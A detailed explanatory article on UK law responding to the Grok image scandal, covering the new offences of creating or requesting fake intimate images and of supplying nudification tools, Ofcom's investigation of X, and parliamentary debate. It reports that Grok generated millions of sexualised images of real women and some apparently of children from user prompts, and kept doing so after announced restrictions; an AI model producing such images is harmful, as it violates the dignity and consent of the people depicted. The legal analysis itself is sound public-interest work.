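# UK law on AI nudification tools after the Grok image scandal

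## The Grok images and the law that stood in January 2026

A nudification tool is software or an online service that turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image. Small apps built for this purpose had circulated for years. At the end of December 2025, a mass audience gained the same ability through Grok, a general-purpose AI tool made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on his social media platform, X. Users used it to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Over the following months, the UK government brought into force an offence of creating such images that Parliament had already passed, banned the making and supply of nudification tools, and obtained the power to bring AI chatbots under online safety law. The criminal offences apply to England and Wales, while the online safety rules cover the whole UK.

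### What Grok made, and what X did about it

The scandal began with an image-editing feature that went live on 29 December 2025. People on X could alter a photograph of somebody else by typing an instruction, and Grok's account then posted the result publicly. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as examples of these instructions.

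Many requests went well beyond swimwear. Liz Kendall, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, told MPs about images of women tied up and gagged, bruised and covered in blood. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes an image that put a bikini on the corpse of a woman a US immigration agent had just killed, and a request to put a Holocaust survivor in a swastika bikini. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child abuse imagery, found that people had also used Grok's standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

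X at first only warned users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Then, on 8 and 9 January, it limited the image function on X to paying subscribers. This had some merit, since payment details make a user traceable. But in DSIT's *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool* (2026), Kendall called it an insult that Grok would still make the images for anyone willing to pay. Users could also easily avoid the limit. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found the tool still open on Grok's own website, with no login and, at most, a tick-box age check.

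On 14 January X went further, announcing a block on editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. It said it and xAI would also stop users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, Futurism reported. A week later the standalone Grok app was reportedly still undressing real people in photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

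### How many images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, published an estimate on 22 January that Grok had generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X in that period. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini model judged whether each image was photorealistic and sexualised and how old the person looked, as Red Hot Cyber reported. People then checked the cases that seemed to involve under-18s, according to Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*. The results table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 65%, and 101 of children. CCDH scaled those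 shares up to the full total and estimated that Grok had made 3,002,712 sexualised images, and 23,338 of children.

The figures are approximate. Sampling error hardly affects the larger one, which has a 95% margin of about 30,000 images either way. It matters more for the estimate of images of children, because the 101 found in the sample are compatible with a true total between about 19,000 and 28,000.

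CCDH's criteria are a bigger source of doubt. Its definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear. The group also cautioned that it had not analysed the original photographs or the prompts, or determined consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images. The number of non-consensual images is lower by an unknown amount, and the number of illegal images would have to be determined separately.

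Other counts found a similar scale. A deliberately conservative review by The New York Times (2026) found that at least 41% of Grok's posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. It did not count imagery of men or children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined an earlier sample of more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Of those people, 81% presented as women, so roughly 43% of the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's share. AI Forensics also found that 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. That is four times CCDH's rate for children, but it includes young people regardless of how they were dressed.

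Removal was also slow. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* noted that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January, the day after X announced its block.

### What the law covered

The criminal law was already sufficient to act on images that showed children. Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, pointed out in a February summary that possessing an intimate or sexual image of anyone under 18 is an offence, whether the image is real or artificial. The Protection of Children Act 1978 also covers making and distributing indecent images of children, including fabricated ones that look like photographs.

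For images of adults, the law focused on sharing. The Online Safety Act 2023 had amended the Sexual Offences Act 2003 to make it an offence to share, or threaten to share, an intimate image of someone without their consent. The offence covers images of people in their underwear and what statute now calls purported intimate images, which look like photographs or films of a real adult in an intimate state but are wholly or partly fabricated.

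That offence is aimed at individuals. A different part of the Online Safety Act places duties on companies that run certain online services, and Ofcom enforces them. A platform like X must assess the risk that its users will encounter illegal content, and must remove such content swiftly once it knows about it. For crimes on a list of priority offences, the platform must also take proportionate steps in advance to keep the content from users. The list covers child sexual abuse material and also the sharing of intimate images, which Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, had made a priority.

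Ofcom judges whether a company's systems are good enough, but does not tell platforms which posts to delete. It can fine a company that falls short up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court for "business disruption measures", which are orders that require payment providers or advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block access to it in the UK.

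Three gaps remained:

- **Creating an image of an adult.** Parliament had passed an offence of creating a purported intimate image, or requesting one, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. But a provision in an Act often has no effect until ministers make regulations to start it, a step known as commencement, and in early January they had not yet done so.
- **Supplying the tool.** No offence covered the making or supply of software that produces such images of adults. Ofcom had already fined one AI nudification site, but for lacking robust age checks, as Ofcom (2026) mentioned when it opened its case against X.
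- **Chatbots.** The Online Safety Act applied to some AI chatbots and missed others, depending on how each one worked.

The first of these gaps was more awkward with Grok on X than with an ordinary app, because the user typed a request and Grok's account posted the picture. A prosecutor relying on the sharing offence would have had to argue that the user had also shared the picture.

### The statement of 12 January and the row over blocking X

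Kendall made a statement to the Commons on 12 January, which Hansard's *Social Media* (2026), the official record, gives in full. Kendall said the creation offence would come into force that week, though it did not take effect until 6 February, and that it would also become a priority offence. The government would also use the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, to ban companies from supplying tools designed to produce intimate images of people without their consent. Kendall accused X of "monetising abuse" with its paywall, and promised Ofcom the government's backing if it chose to use its full powers, including applying to block the site.

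Kendall also told MPs that sharing intimate images was a criminal offence "for both individuals and platforms". This conflated two kinds of liability. An individual who shares an image can be prosecuted, while Ofcom can fine a platform that fails in its duties.

Julia Lopez, the shadow Secretary of State, replied for the Conservatives. According to Hansard, she said that using AI to undress people without consent was wrong and in many cases illegal. The Conservatives supported enforcement by Ofcom and the government's position on nudification tools, but Lopez raised concerns about proportionality. She argued that much of the necessary law already existed and needed enforcing, and that some of the imagery, however degrading, fell in a "legal grey area" that would force police and regulators with limited resources to make hard choices. She said blocking a site with 21 million monthly UK users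 would be an extraordinarily serious step, which no government had proposed for TikTok, Google or Facebook when criminals misused them. She also asked whether ministers had taken advice on American retaliation.

Kendall answered that the Conservatives had passed the Act containing the blocking power, and that President Trump had signed a US law against non-consensual intimate images, the Take It Down Act. Other MPs thought the government was too cautious. The Liberal Democrats wanted Ofcom to restrict access to X immediately and the National Crime Agency to open a criminal investigation. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said that the Online Safety Act had not been designed to cover generative AI, and Kendall conceded that officials had found gaps in its coverage of chatbots.

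Outside Parliament, Musk called the government "fascist" and said it wanted "any excuse for censorship". Newswav's *US official warns UK against 'Russia-style' ban on X over AI-generated images* reported that Sarah Rogers, a US under secretary of state, had accused Britain of contemplating a "Russia-style" ban on X to protect people from bikini images. The Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, replied on 15 January that "free speech is not the freedom to violate consent."

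FIRE, an American free speech group, made a more careful case against a ban. It argued that X and Grok are communication tools, like printing presses and mobile phones, and that the state should prosecute people who use them to make unlawful content and leave the platform open. This is persuasive about X, where most of what a block would remove is lawful speech. It is less persuasive about Grok, which, unlike a printing press, generates the content itself. Prosecution was also only partly available in Britain that week, because asking for a fake intimate image of an adult was not yet a crime. DiResta and Szóka (2026) disagreed with Musk in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*, arguing that talk of free speech was obscuring any ethical responsibility for real harm.

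A block was less likely than the language on either side suggested. Only a court can order one, and only where it is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK. Ofcom described the bar as high and said it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because they could affect freedom of expression.

### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom had contacted X on 5 January and given it until 9 January to explain itself. X met the deadline, and on 12 January, hours before Kendall spoke, Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Ofcom would examine whether X had assessed the risks to its users, taken appropriate steps to stop them seeing intimate image abuse and child abuse material, removed illegal content quickly, and kept children away from pornography.

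The duty to assess risk may be the most important of these. A platform must update its assessment before it makes any significant change to its service, and the editing feature of 29 December appears to be such a change. Sir Jeremy Wright, a Conservative MP, pressed Kendall on this in the Commons because many of a platform's other duties depend on the risks it identifies.

Ofcom welcomed X's block of 14 January but continued its investigation, and the following week it sent X legally binding demands for information. On 3 February it said that such investigations typically take months, and that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of the way the Act applies to chatbots. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI the same day. *Transparency notice*, published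 by Ofcom, explains that Ofcom researchers tested X, and Grok on X, in February and March through accounts that Ofcom controlled. In May X made commitments to Ofcom about hate and terror content, but these were separate from the Grok case (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*).

Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X on 14 October. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), Ofcom had found that age-gated pornography on X remained visible, in certain circumstances, to accounts that had not been verified as belonging to adults. The fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X corrected it. Ofcom then set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content. The case still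 covers intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material.

Six days later Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, appeared before the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee and brought up the perception that the regulator was slow. He said much of its work was highly legal and hard to establish, and gave Grok's nudification as an example: "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know; it just appeared" (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

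Kendall told the Commons in January that Ofcom's investigation must not take "months and months", but it was still open at the start of December 2026. Ofcom had not announced a provisional notice of contravention, which must come before any final decision or fine. It had promised another update before the end of the year.

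## The offence of creating or requesting a fake intimate image

The creation offence exists largely because of Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer. Labour's manifesto had promised to criminalise making sexually explicit deepfakes of adults, but ministers planned to wait for a later crime bill. Owen introduced her own bill, which passed the Lords but had little chance of going further without government support, according to LBC's *Deepfake abuse crackdown a 'really important blow in battle against misogyny'*. She also tried to add the offence to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was already before the Lords, and told peers that the best vehicle was "the one that gets there quickest".

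### What Owen won

Her speeches, collected in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, show that she wanted the offence to depend on consent alone, so that a victim would not have to prove why somebody had made the image. She wanted it to cover requesting an image too, because an abuser could otherwise upload a clothed photograph of the victim to a forum and have a stranger in another country make the fake. She also wanted courts to be able to make offenders delete the images they had made.

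Ministers gave way in stages. They dropped their earlier amendment, and Owen welcomed their concession that a lack of consent was enough for the offence. Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)* (2025) records that they agreed on 28 January 2025 to legislate in the data bill. But their text for the bill's final Lords stage did not cover requests, which they promised to add in the Commons. It also allowed a defence of "reasonable excuse" and made the offence punishable by a fine but not prison.

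Owen tabled amendments on all three points. She and the barrister Lord Pannick feared that courts would read "reasonable excuse" more generously than Parliament intended. Peers defeated the government twice, once by 302 votes to 132, according to Northern Times' *Lords inflict two defeats on Government over new deepfake porn offence*. When MPs debated Grok a year later, Lopez accused the government of opposing these "tougher amendments".

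The final Act includes the request offence and the possibility of prison. It also keeps the defence, but Westminster Brief reports a compromise that Owen proposed and the government supported. The Secretary of State must review how the defence is working and publish the findings within two years of the offence coming into force, by early February 2028.

### Why it took until February 2026

The Act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025. The government's plan for bringing it into force, *Data Use and Access Act 2025*, gave examples of what each of its four stages would include, but the examples did not include section 138, which contains the creation offence.

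Before the scandal, peers were already asking about the delay. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, had answered one question about section 138 in November 2025, and another peer asked on 5 January why it was still not in force. Her reply two weeks later, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026), was that ministers bring many criminal provisions into force by regulations to allow time to manage the effects on the justice system and ensure "operational preparedness".

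Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, a law firm's briefing, noted that some critics had accused the government of "dragging its heels", and credited the Grok controversy with prompting it to act. The timing favours the critics, because ministers signed the regulations three days after Kendall promised action in the Commons. Levitt also named no particular preparation that was still unfinished.

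Kendall promised that the offence would be in force "this week", but *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, made on 15 January, set the date as 6 February. Levitt explained that a 21-day gap is standard for new criminal offences. Wiggin's briefing had already described the law as in force.

Those three weeks mattered because a new offence applies only to acts committed after it takes effect. Anyone who used Grok to make a fake nude of an adult in early January did not commit the creation offence, although sharing the image was already a crime.

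### What a prosecutor must prove

Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added sections 66E to 66H to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Section 66E makes it an offence to intentionally create a purported intimate image of another person without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent.

The consent must be to the creation of the fake, so posting a holiday photograph is not consent to a nude version of it. A person can consent generally, without approving each picture separately. Whether a mistaken belief in consent was reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including any steps the defendant took to find out whether the person consented.

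A purported intimate image has three features:

- It passes for a photograph or film of the person but is at least partly fabricated. This excludes an obvious cartoon.
- The person appears to be an adult. If the overall impression is of someone under 18, the law on child abuse images applies instead.
- The person appears to be in an "intimate state".

The definition of an intimate state comes from the existing sharing offence. Owen had insisted on this so that victims would not face one test for making an image and another for sharing it. Under section 66D of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, the definition covers a sexual act, anything else a reasonable person would consider sexual, exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, and using the toilet. Body parts count as exposed if they are visible through transparent clothing or covered only by underwear. They also count as exposed if they are hidden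 by a black bar or an emoji that covers no more than underwear would. The definition excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", an exception that is important for Grok.

Editing a real photograph counts as creation only if the edit adds a person or something intimate that the original did not show. Brightening or cropping a genuine nude is therefore not an offence under section 66E.

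The prosecution does not have to prove a motive. "Intentionally" describes the act of creating the image, so the offence does not depend on whether the creator wanted to humiliate the victim, obtain sexual gratification or amuse a friend. But someone who asked for an ordinary portrait and unexpectedly received a nude would have a good argument that they did not create it intentionally. A defendant can also try to prove a reasonable excuse, a term the Act does not define.

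### Requests

Section 66F makes it an offence to request a purported intimate image of someone without their consent to the request. It also covers accepting an offer to make such an image, and asking for particular details to appear in one if somebody makes it. The offence is complete even if nobody produces the image, and the recipient of the request can be anywhere in the world.

If a user types an instruction and Grok produces the picture, the user might argue that Grok or its owner created it. Prosecutors do not have to settle that argument if they charge the user with requesting the image rather than creating it.

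The wording is an imperfect fit for chatbots, however, because Owen's campaign was about people who ask other people for these images. A request must be directed to "a particular person or persons" or made available to one or more people. A public post on X that asks Grok to undress someone meets the second condition, since other users can read it. A private prompt in Grok's own app is less certain to qualify. In legislation "person" normally includes a company, so prosecutors could argue that the user was asking xAI. A defendant could reply that typing into a program is not a request to anybody.

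If the tool produces an image, the prosecutor can still use the creation offence. If it does not, the case would depend on the meaning of "person", because English law does not generally punish attempts to commit offences as minor as this one.

### Time limits and penalties

Only magistrates can try these offences, and they must normally receive a case within six months of the crime. Many victims would not discover a fake that quickly. Owen wanted the six months to run from the day the victim found out. Lord Ponsonby, then a justice minister, objected that some victims never find out, citing men convicted of "upskirting" women who never knew.

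Under section 66H, the six-month time limit therefore runs from when the prosecutor has enough evidence, with an outer limit of three years from the offence. If a man makes a fake on 1 March 2026 and the prosecutor receives sufficient evidence on 1 February 2028, the prosecutor has until the end of July 2028 to bring the charge. If the evidence emerges after February 2029, the prosecutor can no longer charge him with the offence.

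The maximum penalty is six months in prison, a fine, or both, which is low by international standards. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, lists maximum sentences for creating fake intimate images of seven years in South Korea, five in Florida and one in the Netherlands.

A court can also take away the image and any device that holds it. This is weaker than the deletion power Owen had sought, since a copy may survive in an online account. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates orders that require offenders to delete every copy they control, but these were not yet in force in August 2026.

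### Were some Grok images in a legal grey area?

Lopez said some of the imagery fell in a "legal grey area", but Kendall said the images "are illegal". The table applies the wording of the Act to some typical cases, assuming a realistic image of an adult who has not consented and a defendant with no reasonable excuse.

| Image or request | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully nude fake | Offence | Exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts |
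| Fake in underwear | Offence | Parts covered only by underwear count as exposed |
| Fake in see-through clothing | Offence | Parts visible through the fabric count as exposed |
| Fake in an ordinary bikini | Probably no offence | Ordinarily seen in public |
| Clothed woman with fake bruises | Probably no offence | An injury is not an intimate state |
| Clothed woman shown tied up and gagged | Uncertain | Depends on whether a reasonable person would consider it sexual |
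| Request for a nude that the tool refuses | Offence if public, uncertain if private | A request must be directed or available to a "person" |

The bikini is the most important of these, since "put her in a bikini" was a typical instruction to Grok. A bikini usually leaves part of the breasts or buttocks bare, which would ordinarily count as exposure. But people wear bikinis at beaches and swimming pools, so the exception for things ordinarily seen in public probably applies. If it does, a fake image of someone in underwear would be criminal but one showing the same amount of skin in a bikini would not, even though the victim consented to neither.

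The answer could change with the details. A transparent bikini would fall under the rule on see-through clothing, and a sexual pose could make the image intimate whatever the woman is wearing. A prosecutor might also argue that a bikini is not "ordinarily seen" in the setting of the original photograph, such as an office. That argument looks weak because the exception concerns the kind of thing the image shows and does not mention the setting.

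Violent images, such as those Kendall described to MPs, are even harder to fit within the definition. Bruises and blood alone do not meet any part of it, however threatening the picture. Many people would see a sexual meaning in a picture of a woman bound and gagged in a bikini, but the Act refers to a person "doing a thing" that is sexual or taking part in a sexual act, and a defendant could argue that the picture shows neither.

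Lopez was therefore right that a grey area existed, and Kendall's claim was too broad. But this does not mean that most of the images were lawful, because instructions such as "remove her clothes", if Grok obeyed them, produced images well inside the definition. The uncertainty also affects the sharing offence, which uses the same test. X's block of 14 January, which included bikinis, probably went further than the criminal law does.

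### What platforms must now do

Kendall had also promised to make creating and requesting these images priority offences under the Online Safety Act. The government tabled the change on 23 February 2026, and it took effect across the UK on 29 June through Schedule 13 to the Crime and Policing Act 2026. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explained that platforms would have to take measures to stop users from encountering content that amounts to either offence.

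Sharing intimate images was already a priority offence, so X had to act against fake nudes that its users posted. The main change is probably that a public post asking for a fake nude can now be priority illegal content, even if no picture follows. Platforms must also manage the risk that people will use their services to commit the offences.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also introduced a deadline for removing images. Starmer announced it on 19 February, according to Hanson (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, and it too has been in force since 29 June. Section 100 requires platforms to have proportionate systems designed to take down a reported intimate image, and any copies they identify, as soon as reasonably practicable and within 48 hours. Search engines have an equivalent duty to remove images from their results.

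The person in the image, or someone acting for them, must make the report. They must declare that it is true and made in good faith, and give contact details and enough information to find the image. The platform can decline if it considers that the image is not intimate or that the report comes from somebody else. The 48-hour removal deadline applies only to images that meet the test in the sharing offence, so a woman who reports a fake of herself in a bikini may have no right to its removal within that time.

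Missing one deadline does not necessarily put a platform in breach, since the duty concerns its systems. But if Ofcom finds a failure and orders changes, ignoring that order without a reasonable excuse is a crime. Levitt told peers that senior executives could be personally liable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. She also promised regulations that would let Ofcom require services to publish their average removal times. In September Ofcom (2026) said it would consult by the end of the year on adding the 48-hour rule to its codes of practice, which describe how platforms can comply.

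### Enforcement

It is unclear whether prosecutors have yet brought a case under section 66E or 66F. Complaints about enforcement have mostly concerned Ofcom. In the January debate, according to Hansard, the Liberal Democrats said Ofcom lacked the resources to take on technology giants. Dame Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, said Ofcom had taken very little legal action against illegal content and asked whether it had the "stomach" to do so.

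On 9 September Ofcom began a programme to check how services prevent the spread of intimate images, with a focus on pornography and messaging services. It expected platforms to be using "hash matching", or something equally effective, by 30 September. Hash matching turns a known image into a digital fingerprint and looks for matches when users upload files. By late October Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two pornography sites, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several other services had blocked UK visitors.

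Hash matching is useful against an image that keeps reappearing, but much less so against a tool like Grok, because each image it produces is new and has no fingerprint to match until somebody finds and submits it.

### The call for evidence on degrading images

Ministers have acknowledged that some abusive images may fall outside the law. Before the Grok scandal, the government's Violence Against Women and Girls Strategy of December 2025 promised a call for evidence on misogynistic images. In the meantime, at Owen's urging, Parliament made it an offence to share a photograph of someone with semen on it, even if the photograph is not intimate. That offence was not yet in force in July 2026.

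The call for evidence opened on 2 December 2026 and will run for eight weeks. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) defines the subject as the misuse of real, altered or synthetic images, intimate or not, to degrade, sexualise, threaten or otherwise harm women and girls. Its examples include using AI to alter a woman's picture and posting the result with derogatory comments. Fakes of women in bikinis or covered in bruises would fit this description.

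The government has not committed to a new offence. The End Violence Against Women Coalition, a campaign group, welcomed the exercise but asked ministers to look beyond criminal law. It wants better ways for victims to seek redress in the civil courts and stronger regulation of the companies that profit from the abuse.

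## The ban on making and supplying nudification tools

The tool offence, in force since 29 June 2026, punishes people who build or provide nudification software, while the creation offence punishes people who make or request fake intimate images. Ministers presented the tool offence as part of their response to the Grok scandal, but they had promised it before the scandal began.

### A promise older than the scandal

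In April 2025, Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, called for a ban on nudification apps. The government promised one in its Violence Against Women and Girls Strategy that December, before X's editing feature went live on the 29th. Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer who had reviewed the regulation of online pornography for the government, also tabled an amendment at the Lords Committee stage of the Crime and Policing Bill.

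Kendall was therefore renewing a commitment when she promised MPs on 12 January that the government would ban the tools. The wording followed on 23 February. In their letter to the Conservative peer Lord Davies that day, Hanson and Levitt traced the new clause to the strategy and Bertin's amendment, and did not mention Grok.

Peers debated the clause on 2 March. Levitt told them the ban would be "the first of its kind in the world", according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), and most of her critics wanted it to go further. The Lords finished with the bill on 25 March, having made 532 amendments, 27 of them against the government's wishes (House of Commons Library, 2026). The tool offence, a government amendment, survived, but a separate offence of possessing a tool, which Bertin proposed and ministers opposed, did not.

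The Crime and Policing Act 2026 received Royal Assent on 29 April, and the ban came into force two months later. The creation offence had taken more than seven months to come into force after Royal Assent. The scandal may well explain why the ban came into force faster, though it does not explain the policy.

### Making, adapting, supplying and offering

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added sections 66I to 66L to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Under section 66I, a person commits an offence if they make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images".

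Writing an undressing app counts as making a generator, and retraining a freely available image model on nude photographs counts as adapting one. A company that runs the app as a website supplies it, and a person who passes the file to a friend probably does too, because the section does not require payment. An advert can be an offer even if nobody responds.

Any one of these acts is enough for the offence, so a seller who has never written code can be guilty, as can a programmer who has not yet released anything. Unlike the creation offence, the tool offence does not require the prosecution to find a fake image or a victim.

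The word "thing" is deliberately broad and includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. "Information in electronic form" should cover a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, which people often share as a file without an app. "Service" covers a website where the software stays on the operator's computers. Hanson and Levitt listed apps, websites, AI models and bots as examples.

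A generator can also be something that facilitates the creation of the images. This could include a small add-on file that does nothing by itself but makes an image model produce nudes it would otherwise not produce.

The ban uses the same definition of an intimate image as the creation offence. A tool that could only put people into ordinary bikinis would probably be lawful to make and sell, since its images would probably not count as intimate.

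### The reasonable person test

Developers of these tools rarely describe them honestly, so the test a court uses to decide a tool's purpose matters a great deal. Under section 66I, the test is whether a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would consider that the defendant was making or supplying the tool for use as a generator.

A disclaimer therefore does not settle whether a tool passes the test. A court could also look at the adverts, the material used to train the model, what the tool does with a photograph by default and what the operator knew about its customers. An app would have little chance of passing if its maker called it a virtual fitting room but its adverts promised to show any woman naked.

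Making intimate images also does not have to be the tool's main function. Levitt told peers that the offence would apply "irrespective of whether that is a primary purpose", so an operator could not avoid liability by adding a few harmless filters to an undressing app. It is less clear how far the offence would extend to a general-purpose AI tool such as Grok.

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and campaigner for children's safety online, complained that the clause would apply only to companies that "absolutely intend" to produce such images. Levitt answered that the criminal law very rarely punishes people for accidents. The test in the Act depends less on intention than this exchange suggests. A developer can sincerely deny wanting anyone to make fake nudes and still be guilty, if an observer who knew the facts would conclude that this was the tool's purpose. Someone whose ordinary photo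 editor unexpectedly produced a nude would have a much better argument.

### How consent comes back in

The creation offence depends on the absence of consent, but section 66I does not mention consent in defining its offence. Hanson and Levitt confirmed that the section covers every generator of intimate images, whether or not people use it to make consensual images.

There is a practical case for not requiring prosecutors to prove that a tool was meant for non-consensual images. When somebody writes or sells a tool, there may not yet be an image, or a person in it who could consent. If prosecutors needed that proof, a supplier could point to terms of service that told users to get permission first.

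A defendant has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from being used to create intimate images of people without their consent. Under the ordinary rule for such defences, the defendant must prove that they more likely than not took those steps, a lower standard than the prosecution must meet for the rest of the case.

If a website lets adult performers make artificial nudes of themselves, it is a generator, and its owner commits the offence unless the defence applies. The defence might succeed if the site compared every uploaded face with a live video of the account holder and rejected photographs of anyone else. Asking users to tick a box confirming that the person in the picture agrees would probably not be enough, because the defence requires *all* reasonable steps and better checks are available.

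The defence depends on the precautions the owner took. An owner who took every reasonable step is not guilty, even if a determined user gets past the checks. But if the owner took no precautions, they are guilty even if every customer so far has used only their own photographs.

This defence is much harder to rely on for software that people download. Once a copy is on somebody else's computer, its maker usually cannot check whose photographs go into it. Any safeguards have to be built into the program before its release, and a skilled user may be able to remove them. The Act does not define which steps are reasonable, so the courts will have to decide case by case.

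### Penalties

The maximum sentence is three years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. The prison term is six times the maximum for creating an image, which reflects the government's aim of targeting those who profit from the abuse. Because the Crown Court can try the offence, the six-month time limit that usually applies to magistrates' cases does not apply. Offenders sentenced to at least 12 months are also subject to the notification rules commonly known as the sex offenders register.

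### Investigators, internet companies and directors

Section 66J contains further defences for people who need to handle these tools as part of their work. They apply to:

- anyone acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world
- members of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ carrying out their agency's functions
- Ofcom's members and staff, and people assisting it, when they act for its online safety work

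Academic researchers have no defence of their own. A university team that built a generator to study how to detect fakes, without working for Ofcom or on a criminal investigation, would probably have to argue that it took all reasonable steps by keeping the tool locked away.

Section 66K protects internet service providers, which here include most companies that offer a service online as well as those that sell internet access. A broadband company does not commit the offence by carrying data between a nudification site and its visitors, or by automatically making temporary copies of that data during transmission.

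A company that stores its users' files, such as a site for sharing code, is also protected if it did not know that a file was a generator when the user uploaded it. Once it knows, it must promptly remove the file or disable access. A host that ignores a report from a victim or campaigner therefore risks losing its protection. The rule covers only what users provide, so it does not protect a company that runs its own nudification service.

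If a company commits the offence with the "consent or connivance" of a director, manager or similar officer, section 66L makes that person guilty too. Connivance broadly means knowing about the offence and letting it happen, so a director who was only careless should not be liable. Equivalent rules apply to partnerships and informal associations, which could matter for tools that a loose group of people runs.

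### Generators of child abuse images

The same Act contains a separate offence for tools that generate sexual images of children. It was already in the bill when ministers added the nudification tool offence, and the two offences share much of their wording, including the definition of a "thing" and the rules for internet companies. Their main differences, based on section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, are as follows.

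| | Tool offence | Child abuse image-generator offence |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Realistic fakes of adults | Indecent photographs and realistic fakes of children, and some drawings and cartoons |
| Acts | Making, adapting, supplying, offering to supply | The same acts, and possession |
| Defence of all reasonable steps | Yes | No |
| Defence of not knowing what the thing was | No | Yes, for possessing, supplying or offering it |
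| Maximum prison sentence | Three years | Five years |
| Status | In force since 29 June 2026 | Not in force in August 2026 |

Most of these differences exist because only adults can consent to intimate images. A child abuse image generator has no lawful use that safeguards could preserve, so a defence based on preventing misuse would make little sense. The law can also treat simply having one as a crime, though a person who received one without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

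Oddly, the offence covering adults took effect before the more serious one, which was in the bill first and carries a higher penalty.

### Should it be a crime to have a tool?

Bertin wanted the ban to cover users as well as suppliers. Her amendment, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, would have made it an offence to intentionally possess, obtain or store software whose "primary purpose" was to create or alter images showing another person in an intimate state. A defendant who proved a reasonable excuse would have had a defence. Conservative and Liberal Democrat spokespeople supported the amendment, and peers added it to the bill as Lords amendment 505.

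Levitt opposed the amendment, arguing that the creation and sharing offences already punished users and that people commonly use these tools through a website or chatbot without ever possessing the software. The amendment might therefore criminalise someone who had downloaded a tool but not someone who used a nearly identical one online.

Sarah Jones, then Minister for Policing and Crime, made a similar argument when the bill returned to the Commons on 14 April. According to Parallel Parliament, she said that a possession offence would not "make a meaningful difference" because the tool offence and the planned rules for chatbots would together amount to an effective ban. The final Act contains no offence of possessing a tool for making intimate images of adults.

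Bertin's main reply was that English prosecutors may be unable to reach a foreign developer, but they can reach a user in England who has downloaded the developer's program. A possession offence would also have let police act when they found the software on a suspect's phone but could not find or recover any images.

Levitt's second reason, the gap between downloaded and online tools, is the weaker one. In the same Act, Parliament made it an offence to possess a generator of child abuse images, even though people can also use those generators through a website. Ministers could have defended the different treatment more convincingly by pointing out that some uses of a tool for images of adults are consensual.

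Her first reason is stronger. The amendment would have added only those cases in which police found the software but could not prove that the suspect had made or requested an image. It would not have covered people who used the tools online. It was also narrower than the tool offence in one respect, because its "primary purpose" test would have excluded software that produced intimate images as a secondary function. Jones was probably right that the practical difference would have been small, though it would have been greatest for downloaded foreign software, to which the tool offence is hard to apply.

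### Operators outside the UK

The offence does not depend on where the tool was made. A person in Manchester who sells access to a foreign app is supplying it in England. British nationals, and companies and associations formed under UK law, can also commit the offence abroad. A Liberal Democrat spokesperson therefore went too far in telling the Lords that the government's clause was limited to UK products and ignored "the global nature of this harm".

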